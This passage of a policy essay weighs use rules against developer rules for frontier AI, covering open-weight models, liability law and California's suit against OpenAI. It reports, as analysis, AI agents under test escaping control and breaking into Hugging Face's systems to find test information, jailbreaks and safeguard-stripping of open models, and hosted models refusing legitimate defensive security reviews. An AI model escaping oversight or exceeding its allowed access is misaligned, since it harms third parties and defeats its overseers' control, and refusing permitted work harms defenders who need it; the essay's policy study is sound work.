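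The damage was probably limited more by the agents' aim than by their abilities. They had enough access to do much worse, but they were looking for information about a test. METR did not investigate whether they would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, so that remains uncertain. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. The claim that it was a major warning shot is easier to support than the claim that it may be the last.

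### Is a test a use?

Ng's best response may be to accept that running a test is itself a use. Governments already regulate laboratories that handle dangerous germs, long before anyone sells a vaccine. A similar rule could require anyone who runs AI agents without safeguards on hacking tasks to isolate them, monitor them and report escapes. Because the rule would apply to running these tests and not to making a model, it would cover a government institute or security company that tests somebody else's model, but not a developer that runs no such tests.

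This implies that the law may need to act before an application exists, which Ng's Senate statement does not allow for. The rule would also be hard to keep narrow. The trouble at OpenAI began in May during ordinary training, when one agent was trying to complete a spreadsheet and another needed a missing file about proteins. A rule about hacking tests would have covered neither. Legislators could extend it to all training and testing in which a highly capable model can act on a computer, but it would then apply to practically every frontier developer, whatever its models were later used for, and would in effect be a rule for developers.

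A rule on internal use would still differ from much of SB 1047, because it would require developers to control what happens on their own machines rather than consider what customers and strangers might do with a model. Premise 2, that a developer cannot foresee or control what others do, is no objection to such a rule, because nobody else is using the model yet.

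## What can use rules do once model weights are public?

While a developer is testing a model, every copy runs on machines the developer controls. After it publishes the weights, other people run copies that it can't count. Premise 2, that a developer cannot foresee or control what others do, is strongest at this stage, and much more depends on use rules than before.

Many use rules work just as well with an open model. If the company behind the hospital diagnosis assistant builds it on downloaded weights, a medical regulator can still demand trials, inspect the hospital and take the assistant off the market, because the company can be identified and located and has customers to lose. This is true wherever the weights came from. In this respect use rules reach further than developer rules, since a national law can bind every hospital in the country but not every AI developer in the world.

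But someone planning a cyberattack won't register a product or volunteer for inspection, and if the model's weights are public, no provider can block their access either.

### Five controls that depend on a provider

| Control | Hosted model | Open weights on the user's own machines |
|---|---|---|
| Identify users | The provider can ask who they are, though it often knows little beyond an account and a payment card | Nobody has to register |
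| Watch for misuse | The provider receives every request and can keep records | Only the user sees the requests |
| Cut off a user | The provider closes the account, though the user may open another | Impossible |
| Fix a fault | One update reaches everyone | The developer can publish a new version, but users can keep the old one |
| Withdraw the model | The provider switches it off | Impossible |

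AISI's July 2026 analysis *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the loss of these options as permanent.

The US government tested the last control on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic received a letter ordering it to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and on its own staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to switch off both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

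Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government feared hostile users could jailbreak the models. In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, and on 30 June Anthropic announced that the remaining controls had eased enough for Fable to return worldwide.

This worked because both models ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* noted that the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, one day after the order. A similar order against GLM-5.2 might have removed it from American download sites, but copies already on private machines would have kept running.

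The shutdown also exposed a weakness in the first control. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* reports that Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, so it could not exclude foreigners without excluding everyone. Customers lost the models over what Anthropic called a narrow jailbreak, which had revealed a few minor, known flaws. A government can't take an open model away from its users this way, and AISI counts that stability among the benefits of open weights.

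Providers don't always use their controls well either. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker of modest skill who broke into at least 14 companies with help from two hosted models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker claimed to have permission. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Still, the two providers had received every request and could have investigated, whereas no provider would have seen the requests if the hacker had run an open model at home.

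Some companies run open models on their own servers for paying customers, and a law could require these hosts to identify users and monitor for misuse, much as Narayanan and Kapoor suggested. Such a rule would have some effect on the use of large open models because few people own the hardware to run them. GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 320 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary graphics card can hold. But a server with eight large AI chips can hold it, and at $2 per chip per hour, the server would cost $16 an hour to rent. The company renting it out can tell that the server is in use but doesn't see the requests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best models within a year or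 less. A rule for hosts would therefore stop careless criminals more often than determined ones.

### Why both sides cite the same fact

Further training can remove an open model's safeguards, so Ng concluded in *Blenders Versus Bombs* that the law can't fairly hold a developer responsible for what other people do with its model. Supporters of frontier AI bills agree that safeguards can be removed, but conclude that the law should apply to the decision to publish, because that is the developer's last chance to prevent misuse.

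They are looking at different moments. When an attacker runs a downloaded copy, the developer can do nothing. A month before publishing the weights, the same developer could have tested the model, trained it differently, delayed its release or kept it on its own servers.

Premise 2 also combines two claims, that developers can't control misuse and that they can't foresee it. The ease of removing safeguards supports the first claim but weakens the second, because a developer can be almost certain that somebody will remove them from its model, even if it doesn't know who.

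It can therefore test the model on that assumption. Before OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, its researchers trained a copy to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this copy was still less capable than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" risk level. The result contributed to the decision to publish. A law could require a test like this.

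Ng's better objection concerns what happens if the test goes badly. The provider of a hosted model can tighten its controls, but a developer that wants to publish weights has almost none to tighten, so it may have to make the model less capable or not publish it. The same duty of reasonable care would apply to both developers, but for the most capable open models it could amount to a ban. This would be less of a problem if developers could build safeguards that last after the weights are published.

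### Can safeguards survive publication?

Early safeguards for open-weight models mostly tried to make a finished model harder to retrain. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined some of these methods and found that small changes to the test could make a seemingly durable safeguard fail. They warned that such evaluations easily give people false confidence.

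In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from models' training data, rather than training the models to withhold dangerous knowledge. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and then tried to teach them the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by earlier methods, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

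This is the most encouraging result so far, but it leaves a large gap because the filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. The models were also tiny by current standards (GLM-5.3 has about 46 times as many parameters), and a larger model might work out some of what the filter removed.

Filtering training data also suits biology better than hacking. A developer can leave out specialised papers on dangerous viruses and still have a useful chatbot, but hacking ability comes with general programming skill. AISI judged in 2026 that no current approach guarantees the safety of open models, though combining several could meaningfully reduce the risk.

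Data filtering is a problem for the case against developer rules. Only the developer can filter a model's training data, and this happens before there is any application, so a use rule can't require it.

Some developers of open models don't seem to try very hard to prevent misuse. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while none worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. That research was published for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but SaferAI's result also suggests that GLM's safeguards are weak. Even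 a removable safeguard has some value, because it stops people who lack the skill or patience to remove it.

### How far behind are open models?

If an equally capable open model always appears a few months later, a rule that keeps the best models on their developers' servers can only delay open access to those capabilities. Estimates of the delay vary with what people measure.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares scores on a general index of AI ability. On 3 December the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score that a hosted Claude model had first reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The gap is longer in cybersecurity, where *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed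 models of six to seven months earlier.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released through most of 2025, so the gap in cybersecurity had narrowed by the summer. These figures may still understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. A likely reason is that developers can train, deliberately or not, on material that resembles a public test.

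All these estimates count from a closed model's public release, which comes after its developer has finished training it. A law that made developers warn defenders about unreleased models could therefore give defenders a somewhat longer head start.

### What is a head start worth?

A few months' delay prevents damage only if people use the time. Suppose a new model can find serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders who have access to it fix those flaws at a steady pace over *T* months. An equally capable open model appears *L* months after they start, and from then on the damage each month is proportional to the flaws that remain. If the hosted model causes no damage in the meantime, the head start avoids this share of the damage that immediate publication would have caused:

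share avoided = 1 − (1 − L / T)²

| Time needed to fix everything | 3-month head start | 6.5-month head start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 44% | 79% |
| 5 years | 10% | 20% |

The model is crude, and its assumption that nobody misuses the hosted version is optimistic, but it shows why a short delay can help a lot with a web browser that updates itself and much less with factory equipment that nobody has patched in years. If defenders do nothing during the delay, the same damage happens later.

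Defenders did use one recent head start. Fasano and colleagues recounted that in April Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months later, they judged GLM-5.3 comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete attacks. But software can remain vulnerable after a flaw is found, and a fix can help attackers by revealing where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users, at roughly $1,000 per release.

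Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview even though no law required it to. A rule for developers adds to the head start only if it changes what someone would otherwise have done, for example by making a developer protect its weights from theft or keep a dangerous model on its own servers when it had planned to publish the weights. The leading American developers already keep their best models on their own servers.

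Blocking a release can achieve almost nothing when the developer is further back. Amazon published the weights of Ergo, the best American open model, on 1 December, 27 days after the higher-scoring Kimi K3.1 Pro became public. Blocking Ergo would have denied attackers very little, unless it was stronger in some particular dangerous skill, which only a test could show.

### Developers beyond the law's reach

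The most practical objection to developer rules for open models is that one country's law doesn't bind developers elsewhere, and the Ergo example supports it. The strongest open models in 2026 are Chinese. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* argued that if Congress restricted American open models, foreign researchers would keep using the others. It added that restricting the use of open models would leave American security researchers less able to examine models that everyone else could still download.

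This is a strong argument against a national ban on open weights. It is weaker against rules for whichever developer first reaches a dangerous capability, because those rules can protect the head start while it lasts. In 2026 that developer has usually been American. The objection also applies to some use rules. American law forbids hacking American companies, but Uren's hacker lived in Addis Ababa, and prosecuting an attacker abroad may be as hard as regulating a developer abroad.

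Foreign governments may restrict open models for their own reasons. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) reported in July that Beijing was considering export controls on open models, and suspected that the frequent release of highly capable ones was ending. Releases have continued so far, and the weights of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro both came out after that report.

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model in controlled settings, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). So a developer of open models can stage a release without American law requiring it. But if defenders need a year to fix everything, the formula gives a saving of only about 8% for a two-week delay.

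### Open models in the hands of defenders

Open models also help the people under attack. Hosted models refused to help Hugging Face investigate the July break-in because their filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Using the open model GLM-5.2, the company did work in hours that would usually have taken days. It also kept the stolen credentials and attack records on its own machines.

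Ng (2026), in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, took this as a clear example of open models making cyber defence easier. Ng's team had a similar experience soon afterwards (*Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, Ng 2026). Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would not complete a security review of the team's own software, so the team used Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2.

Providers could respond by vetting defenders in advance and giving them less restricted models, as Anthropic does with Mythos. That helps organisations that apply early, but a small company in the middle of an attack can't wait for approval. Ng is right to count the refusals as a drawback of hosted safeguards.

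It is less clear how far the example applies to the newest models. AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier, and it was still good enough for Hugging Face. A rule that delayed publication of only the most capable models would have left GLM-5.2 available, though defenders need the newest abilities most when attackers have them too.

On 24 July, days after these events became public, technology companies and industry groups released an open letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". The 32 original signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). There were 235 by early August, by Willison's count in *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Chow's *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight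 models* (2026) reports that the signatories wanted policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". They argued that open models spread economic benefits, let more people find and repair faults, and give defenders tools as good as the attackers'. They also wrote that relying only on closed models would create single points of failure.

The signatories also conceded, in the text that Microsoft published, that after release "the weights are beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The concession is notable because many signatories sell chips, computing or products built on open models. They concluded that governments should not prohibit open weights. Governments could accept that and still require developers to test a model before publishing it, since a developer that knows it can't correct a mistake later has more reason to look for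 one first.

### Dangerous compared with what?

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that an open model should be judged by its *marginal risk*, the danger it adds to what people can already do with other tools. Under their framework, an evaluator names a specific threat, establishes how common it is without open models and how good the existing defences are, and then looks for evidence that an open model makes things worse. The evaluator also asks how easily society could defend itself against the added danger and states the assumptions behind the answer. When they applied this framework to earlier research on threats such as bioweapons and cyberattacks, they found too little evidence to determine the marginal risk.

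The standard is sensible, and developers of hosted models use it too. When Anthropic objected to the June order, it argued that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

The standard gives a mixed result for GLM-5.3. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Earlier open models were months behind that level, so publishing the weights gave attackers something new. But Blanco also cites AI researcher Nathan Lambert's view that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its release. That is evidence against the most alarming predictions, but it isn't conclusive, because a month is short and victims often don't know which tools an attacker used.

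Regulators who apply the standard carelessly could approve every release. If each new open model is 10% more dangerous than the one before, and regulators treat 10% as negligible, the danger roughly triples after 12 releases (1.1¹² ≈ 3.1) even though every release passes. Regulators can avoid this by comparing each new model's danger with the level at a fixed date, or with the level that existing defences can handle.

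Applying the marginal risk standard also requires someone to measure what a model can do before its weights are public. If regulators wait to count attacks after release, they can't recall the model. Marginal risk is therefore a good reason to allow the release of most open models, and also a reason to require tests of the few that might be first to offer a dangerous ability.

### Can society adapt?

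In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) expected dangerous capabilities to spread eventually whatever governments do, because training a model to a given level keeps getting cheaper. They proposed three ways to respond once a capability is widespread. Society can try to prevent harmful use, for example through criminal law. It can also defend itself to limit the damage, and repair the damage afterwards. For an attack on a power grid, these might mean prosecuting hackers, securing the control systems and keeping spare transformers.

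Uren takes a more one-sided view, arguing that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as capable as Mythos 5 at home. Uren thinks governments can't keep such models from criminals, so they should focus on securing computer systems. By that reasoning, strict safeguards on hosted models mostly inconvenience honest customers until an open model catches up.

Bernardi and colleagues saw adaptation as a complement to rules on developing and releasing models. Two of them, Heim and Anderljung, had argued for such rules elsewhere. These rules help because adaptation takes time. A power company that needs a year to replace its control systems is much better off if it learns about a new kind of attack six months before criminals can carry it out.

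Adaptation is hardest for biological weapons. Developers produced Covid-19 vaccines faster than any before them, but Britain did not authorise the first one until December 2020, almost 11 months after the virus's genome was published. That is longer than any of the measured lags, and nobody could start designing the vaccine until they knew which virus to target.

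## Would use rules be enough to prevent the harm?

Premise 4, that use rules can deal with the harms of AI, is most convincing for harms that happen often, get noticed, and have perpetrators who can pay damages or go to prison. In TIME, Ng urged governments to fund research into AI harms that nobody has identified yet, and then to target the applications responsible. That order works if society can tolerate the first few cases.

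### Deepfake pornography and fake reviews

Ng's two examples of good use rules both concern harms of this kind. One is the Defiance Act, which would let victims of deepfake pornography sue the people who make or share it. The Senate passed it in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. The Senate passed a new version in January 2026.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of real people without their consent, including realistic AI fakes. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against those that don't. The Act covers fakes made with any model, whether open-weight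 or hosted. Almost every state has its own ban too, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a guide for legislators by a Harvard law student and a Minnesota law professor.

These laws mostly apply after someone has made and shared an image. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X got its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs and post the results publicly. Prosecutors would need years to pursue that many people one by one. Grok's developer, xAI, restricted the feature for everyone at once after a public outcry. So a developer's controls can add protection beyond a use rule, even for the harm Ng chose as an example.

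Ng's other example was the FTC's rule against fake reviews, which is binding, although the TIME essay calls it guidance. It has been in force since October 2024 and carries fines of more than $50,000 per violation. It covers businesses that write, buy or sell fake reviews, whether a person or a model wrote them. In December 2025 the agency announced that it had sent warning letters to ten companies.

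In 2024 the FTC also accused Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool, of giving customers the means to deceive people, because the tool could produce a detailed review from almost no information. Rytr agreed to stop offering the review feature. A year later the commission, under new leadership, cancelled the settlement order, saying that its complaint had not described a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation. Rytr was a deployer with a fairly specific product, so a rule that targets applications doesn't settle who is responsible when a customer misuses one.

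Use rules can also be too broad. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that federal courts blocked laws against election deepfakes in Hawaii and California because they could have discouraged parody and satire.

### Screening orders for DNA

Some controls apply to things an attacker needs other than the model or the AI product. Someone who wants to make a virus without a natural sample has to obtain its genetic material. Biologists routinely order custom DNA by sending a company the sequence they want. Many of these companies compare each order with the genes of dangerous viruses and toxins, and if it matches, they check who the customer is before shipping it.

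Screening has a large advantage over safeguards on a model, because it works the same way whether the attacker got advice from a hosted model, an open model or a textbook. It also fits Ng's proposal that agencies map the steps to a biological weapon and block them. Curl and Rozenshtein likewise recommend strengthening defences rather than restricting capabilities where possible, but they accept that it isn't always possible and give nuclear weapons as the example.

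Screening of DNA orders has had gaps. A 2024 federal framework required it only for DNA bought with federal research money, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise the framework. With the FBI's approval, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt tested the system by ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and reported in 2024 that 36 had filled the order. An attacker would still have had to assemble the fragments correctly, which is difficult, but the suppliers were meant to catch the orders.

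AI can also make screening harder. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues used protein-design models to rewrite known toxins so that their sequences looked unfamiliar but the toxins might still work. Screening programs missed many of them. After the researchers warned the suppliers, improved software caught about 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to work. They could give that warning because they had studied what the design models could do.

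DNA screening is still worth doing, and is probably among the best measures that regulate use to prevent a catastrophe. But it covers only one route to one kind of weapon. A cyberattack requires no physical materials from a supplier, so there is no order for a company to inspect.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

Lawyers and economists often try to place responsibility on the *least-cost avoider*, the person who can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. A landlord can repair a broken stair for less than it would cost every visitor to take precautions against it, so the landlord should pay if someone falls. The law professor Guido Calabresi developed the idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970).

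Curl and Rozenshtein apply it to a chatbot that gives a user false medical information. The developer could have trained the model to be more careful about medical claims, the deployer could have added warnings, a platform could have labelled the answer, and the user could have checked it. They say reasonable people will disagree about which is cheapest. In the hospital example, the software company can test the diagnosis assistant on real patient records, which the developer doesn't have. But if the underlying model invents drug names in every product built on it, one repair by the developer would cost much less than hundreds of repairs by deployers.

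Curl and Rozenshtein suggest holding developers and deployers liable for unpredictable failures such as invented facts. They think the principle may make the user liable for deliberate misuse, since the user chooses whether to do harm. They suggest that *joint and several liability* may be appropriate for material that is harmful in any context, such as sexual images of children. Under that rule, a victim can collect the full amount from any responsible party, which gives each party a reason to prevent the harm.

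Their suggestion about deliberate misuse supports Ng, since a criminal can prevent an attack simply by not carrying it out. But the law has to be able to influence whoever it holds responsible, and Curl and Rozenshtein warn that ordinary enforcement works poorly against anonymous criminals, foreign adversaries and AI systems acting on their own. If the law can't reach the attacker, we need to ask which of the remaining parties can most easily prevent the harm. For a hosted model that may be the provider, because it sees the requests. After somebody downloads an open model, it may be only the potential victims. OpenAI's July break-in involved no malicious user, so the remaining parties are OpenAI and Hugging Face, to the extent that Hugging Face could have guarded its login credentials better.

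The same guide warns supporters of developer rules that measures become blunter the further upstream they apply. Whoever controls the chips or the training data can't tell what people will do with the finished model, whereas a deployer can ban one use and leave the others alone. Curl and Rozenshtein class model developers as downstream, along with deployers and platforms, and reserve "upstream" for chips, cloud computing and data. Their reasoning still applies to developers to some degree, because a developer knows less about how people use its model than a hospital software company knows about its customers. They add that precise downstream rules need someone to monitor individual uses, and that this job may fall to companies without the money or the motive to do it well.

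### When are safety rules better than lawsuits?

Society can make people careful by letting victims sue after they are harmed or by requiring precautions beforehand. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared the two in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) and identified four factors that matter in choosing between them.

Two considerations usually favour liability over safety rules. The people who run a risky activity often know more about its dangers and benefits than a regulator does, so a regulator may require the wrong precautions. Lawsuits also cost nothing to administer unless somebody gets hurt, whereas a regulator has to inspect everyone. Two other considerations favour safety rules. Liability deters too little if the person responsible can't pay for the whole harm, or if victims are unlikely to sue successfully, perhaps because they can't tell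 who caused the harm.

The answers for a catastrophic cyberattack, in which a criminal misuses a product built on a hosted model, might look like this:

| Shavell's test | Developer | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows more than a regulator? | Yes, about the model | Yes, about its product and customers | Yes, about their own plans |
| Could pay for the harm? | In part, if it is rich | Usually not | No |
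| Likely to lose a lawsuit? | Only if someone traces the attack to the model and proves fault | Only if someone traces it to the product and proves fault | Only if someone identifies them and a court can reach them |
| Cost of supervising in advance | Fairly low, because there are few frontier developers | High, because there are many deployers | Prohibitive |

The case for safety rules here is strongest when the rules apply to developers. Few users or deployers could pay for a catastrophe either, but a government can't inspect them all in advance. Ng's position is still stronger on knowledge, because a state agency knows much less about a new model than the lab that trained it. That is a good reason not to write detailed technical precautions into law. It is a weaker objection to requiring tests and disclosure, because the developer would use its own knowledge to run the tests and would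 share some of that knowledge with the regulator.

By the same tests, however, regulators can deal with fake reviews without supervising model developers. Each review does limited damage, the business that benefits can usually pay a fine, and a regulator who reads enough reviews may spot a pattern.

Shavell thought legislators could combine methods. American nuclear operators, for instance, must follow safety rules, carry insurance and contribute to a fund for victims. Curl and Rozenshtein reach a similar view about AI. They favour prevention more strongly for harms that are fast or irreversible, and note that victims who rely on lawsuits must first bear the loss and then find a lawyer.

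### A $10 billion harm (an invented example)

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines people who are *judgment-proof*, meaning that a court can order them to pay but they don't have the money. Somebody with $1 million treats a possible $10 million judgment much like a possible $1 million one, and so has too little reason to be careful.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, and a $20 million precaution would halve that chance. The precaution would reduce the expected harm from $100 million to $50 million, saving society more than it costs. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would buy it.

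Now suppose the person in charge can lose only what they own. Under strict liability, where care is no defence, the precaution cuts their chance of losing everything from 1% to 0.5%. A company with assets of *A* therefore saves 0.005 × *A* in expected liability, and buys the precaution only if that exceeds $20 million:

0.005 × A > $20 million, so A > $4 billion

A developer with $5 billion would save $25 million by taking the precaution, so it takes it. One with $2 billion would save only $10 million and doesn't take it, although the danger to everyone else is the same.

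A negligence rule does better in this example. If a court would count the $20 million precaution as reasonable care, a developer that takes it owes nothing even if the harm happens. The precaution then removes the whole 1% chance of liability, and a developer needs only $2 billion to break even:

| Who decides | Assets | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | $5 billion | $25 million | $50 million |
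| Smaller developer | $2 billion | $10 million | $20 million |
| Deployer | $50 million | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| User | $100,000 | $500 | $1,000 |

These figures assume that victims always trace the harm and win their cases. If they succeed only half the time, all the savings halve, and a developer needs $8 billion under strict liability or $4 billion under negligence. SB 1047's reasonable-care standard would have resembled the negligence column, though it would also have let the Attorney General act on some dangers before they caused damage.

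The user in the table could lose at most $100,000, so a 1% chance of losing it is an expected loss of $1,000. A use rule can add prison, which frightens people who have no money to lose. But deterrence research that Curl and Rozenshtein cite finds that the certainty of punishment matters far more than its severity. A long prison sentence therefore does little to deter an attacker who expects to escape detection or lives beyond the reach of the police, and it may do nothing to deter one who is willing to die.

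Some developers can pay far more than $5 billion, but some harms are also much larger than $10 billion. David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. No company could pay for an engineered pandemic on that scale. Compulsory insurance helps with smaller disasters if the insurer can identify careless developers and charge them more, but an insurer that promised to cover trillions of dollars could not pay either.

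The example depends heavily on the initial 1% chance of disaster. With the same harm and precaution, the $20 million is worth spending only if that chance exceeds 0.4%. Someone who shares Ng's low estimate of catastrophic risk can accept Shavell's reasoning and still reject the precaution. A regulator could also require a $20 million precaution that doesn't reduce the risk. The judgment-proof problem shows that lawsuits and fines can fail to deter a large danger adequately, but it doesn't show how large the danger is or which precautions reduce it.

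### What does a motor manufacturer owe?

American liability law already has a rule much like Ng's argument about motors. Under the *component parts doctrine*, the maker of a sound component is generally not liable when somebody else builds it into a dangerous product. Section 5 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) sets out the rule. The institute is a private body whose summaries of case law influence judges but don't bind them.

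The doctrine has protected companies in hard cases. DuPont sold Teflon to a company that used it in jaw implants, many of which broke down inside patients. In the 1990s several federal appeals courts refused to hold DuPont liable. DuPont had warned the company that it did not make Teflon for medical use, and it had not designed the implants.

Section 5 has two exceptions. The component maker is liable if the component itself was defective and the defect caused the injury, as when a motor's faulty insulation starts a fire. It is also liable if it took a substantial part in building the component into the product, and that integration made the product defective and caused the injury. A motor company that helped design a blender whose blades keep turning with the lid off might fall under this exception. Just giving technical advice about the motor would not normally be enough.

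For AI, a court would first have to treat the model as a product, and courts have often treated software and information differently from physical goods. If it did, the developer of a hosted model might get less protection than a motor maker. If the hospital software company simply sends requests to the developer's servers, the developer has probably not taken a substantial part in designing the diagnosis assistant. It might have if its engineers had specially trained the model to read that company's patient records. Updates are harder to judge, because if the developer updates the hosted model and the assistant then starts missing dangerous drug combinations, the developer's own change has altered the finished product.

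After a 14-year-old's suicide, his mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI. She also sued Google, alleging that it had helped build its own model into the company's app. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed her claim against Google as a component maker to proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before the court decided whether Google was liable.

Open weights fit the doctrine better. The hospital software company can download and alter them without the developer knowing the company exists, which is close to DuPont's position. The exception for defects would still apply. An injured person might argue that a model was defective because its developer could have filtered dangerous biology out of the training data and didn't. They would normally have to show that filtering was a reasonable alternative design and that leaving it out made the model unreasonably dangerous,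 which would be difficult if the filter also removed useful knowledge.

The doctrine is less helpful for deliberate attacks. It covers injuries from defective products, and a criminal who asks a chatbot for hacking advice hasn't built one. A court would more likely ask whether the developer was careless, whether it could have foreseen the crime, and whether the criminal's choice broke the causal link between that carelessness and the damage.

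The component parts doctrine shows that courts largely agree with Ng about what a motor manufacturer should pay for, and a legislature could put a similar protection into a frontier AI law. But the doctrine only limits who pays for an injury. It has never exempted a component maker from safety tests that a statute requires, such as those for aircraft engines.

### California's suit against OpenAI

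Governments have begun trying to use existing law against developers. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under the state's unfair competition law and for *public nuisance*, an old legal category for conduct that endangers or interferes with the public, such as polluting a river. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its precautions and obstructing the state's investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

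California is asking a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). A company spokesperson replied that the suit singled out OpenAI over a problem every major lab has identified, and pointed to the reports and stronger safeguards the company has produced since July.

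All of this remains undecided. The two sides may even disagree about how OpenAI learned that it had lost control. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it found out from Hugging Face, while OpenAI's technical report credits an internal alert on 19 July. The legal questions are at least as open. A California appeals court accepted a public nuisance claim against makers of lead paint in 2017, but Oklahoma's highest court rejected one against an opioid manufacturer in 2021. Most of the known damage in July was to a single company, so the state will have to show that OpenAI's testing threatens the wider public.

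The deception claim may be easier to prove, since a court can compare what OpenAI promised with what it did. But a developer that promised nothing about its testing could be just as careless without deceiving anyone. The nuisance claim could cover the carelessness itself. If California wins on that claim, the judge might order OpenAI to monitor or isolate its tests. That order would amount to a developer rule for one company, imposed after an attack, and other developers would have to guess whether the same duties applied to them.

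At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users, Boone reports. These cases fit Ng's approach better, because they concern a finished product with customers. Florida's June complaint includes claims for negligence and strict liability as well as deception, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The strict liability claim could help settle whether a chatbot counts as a product.

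### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

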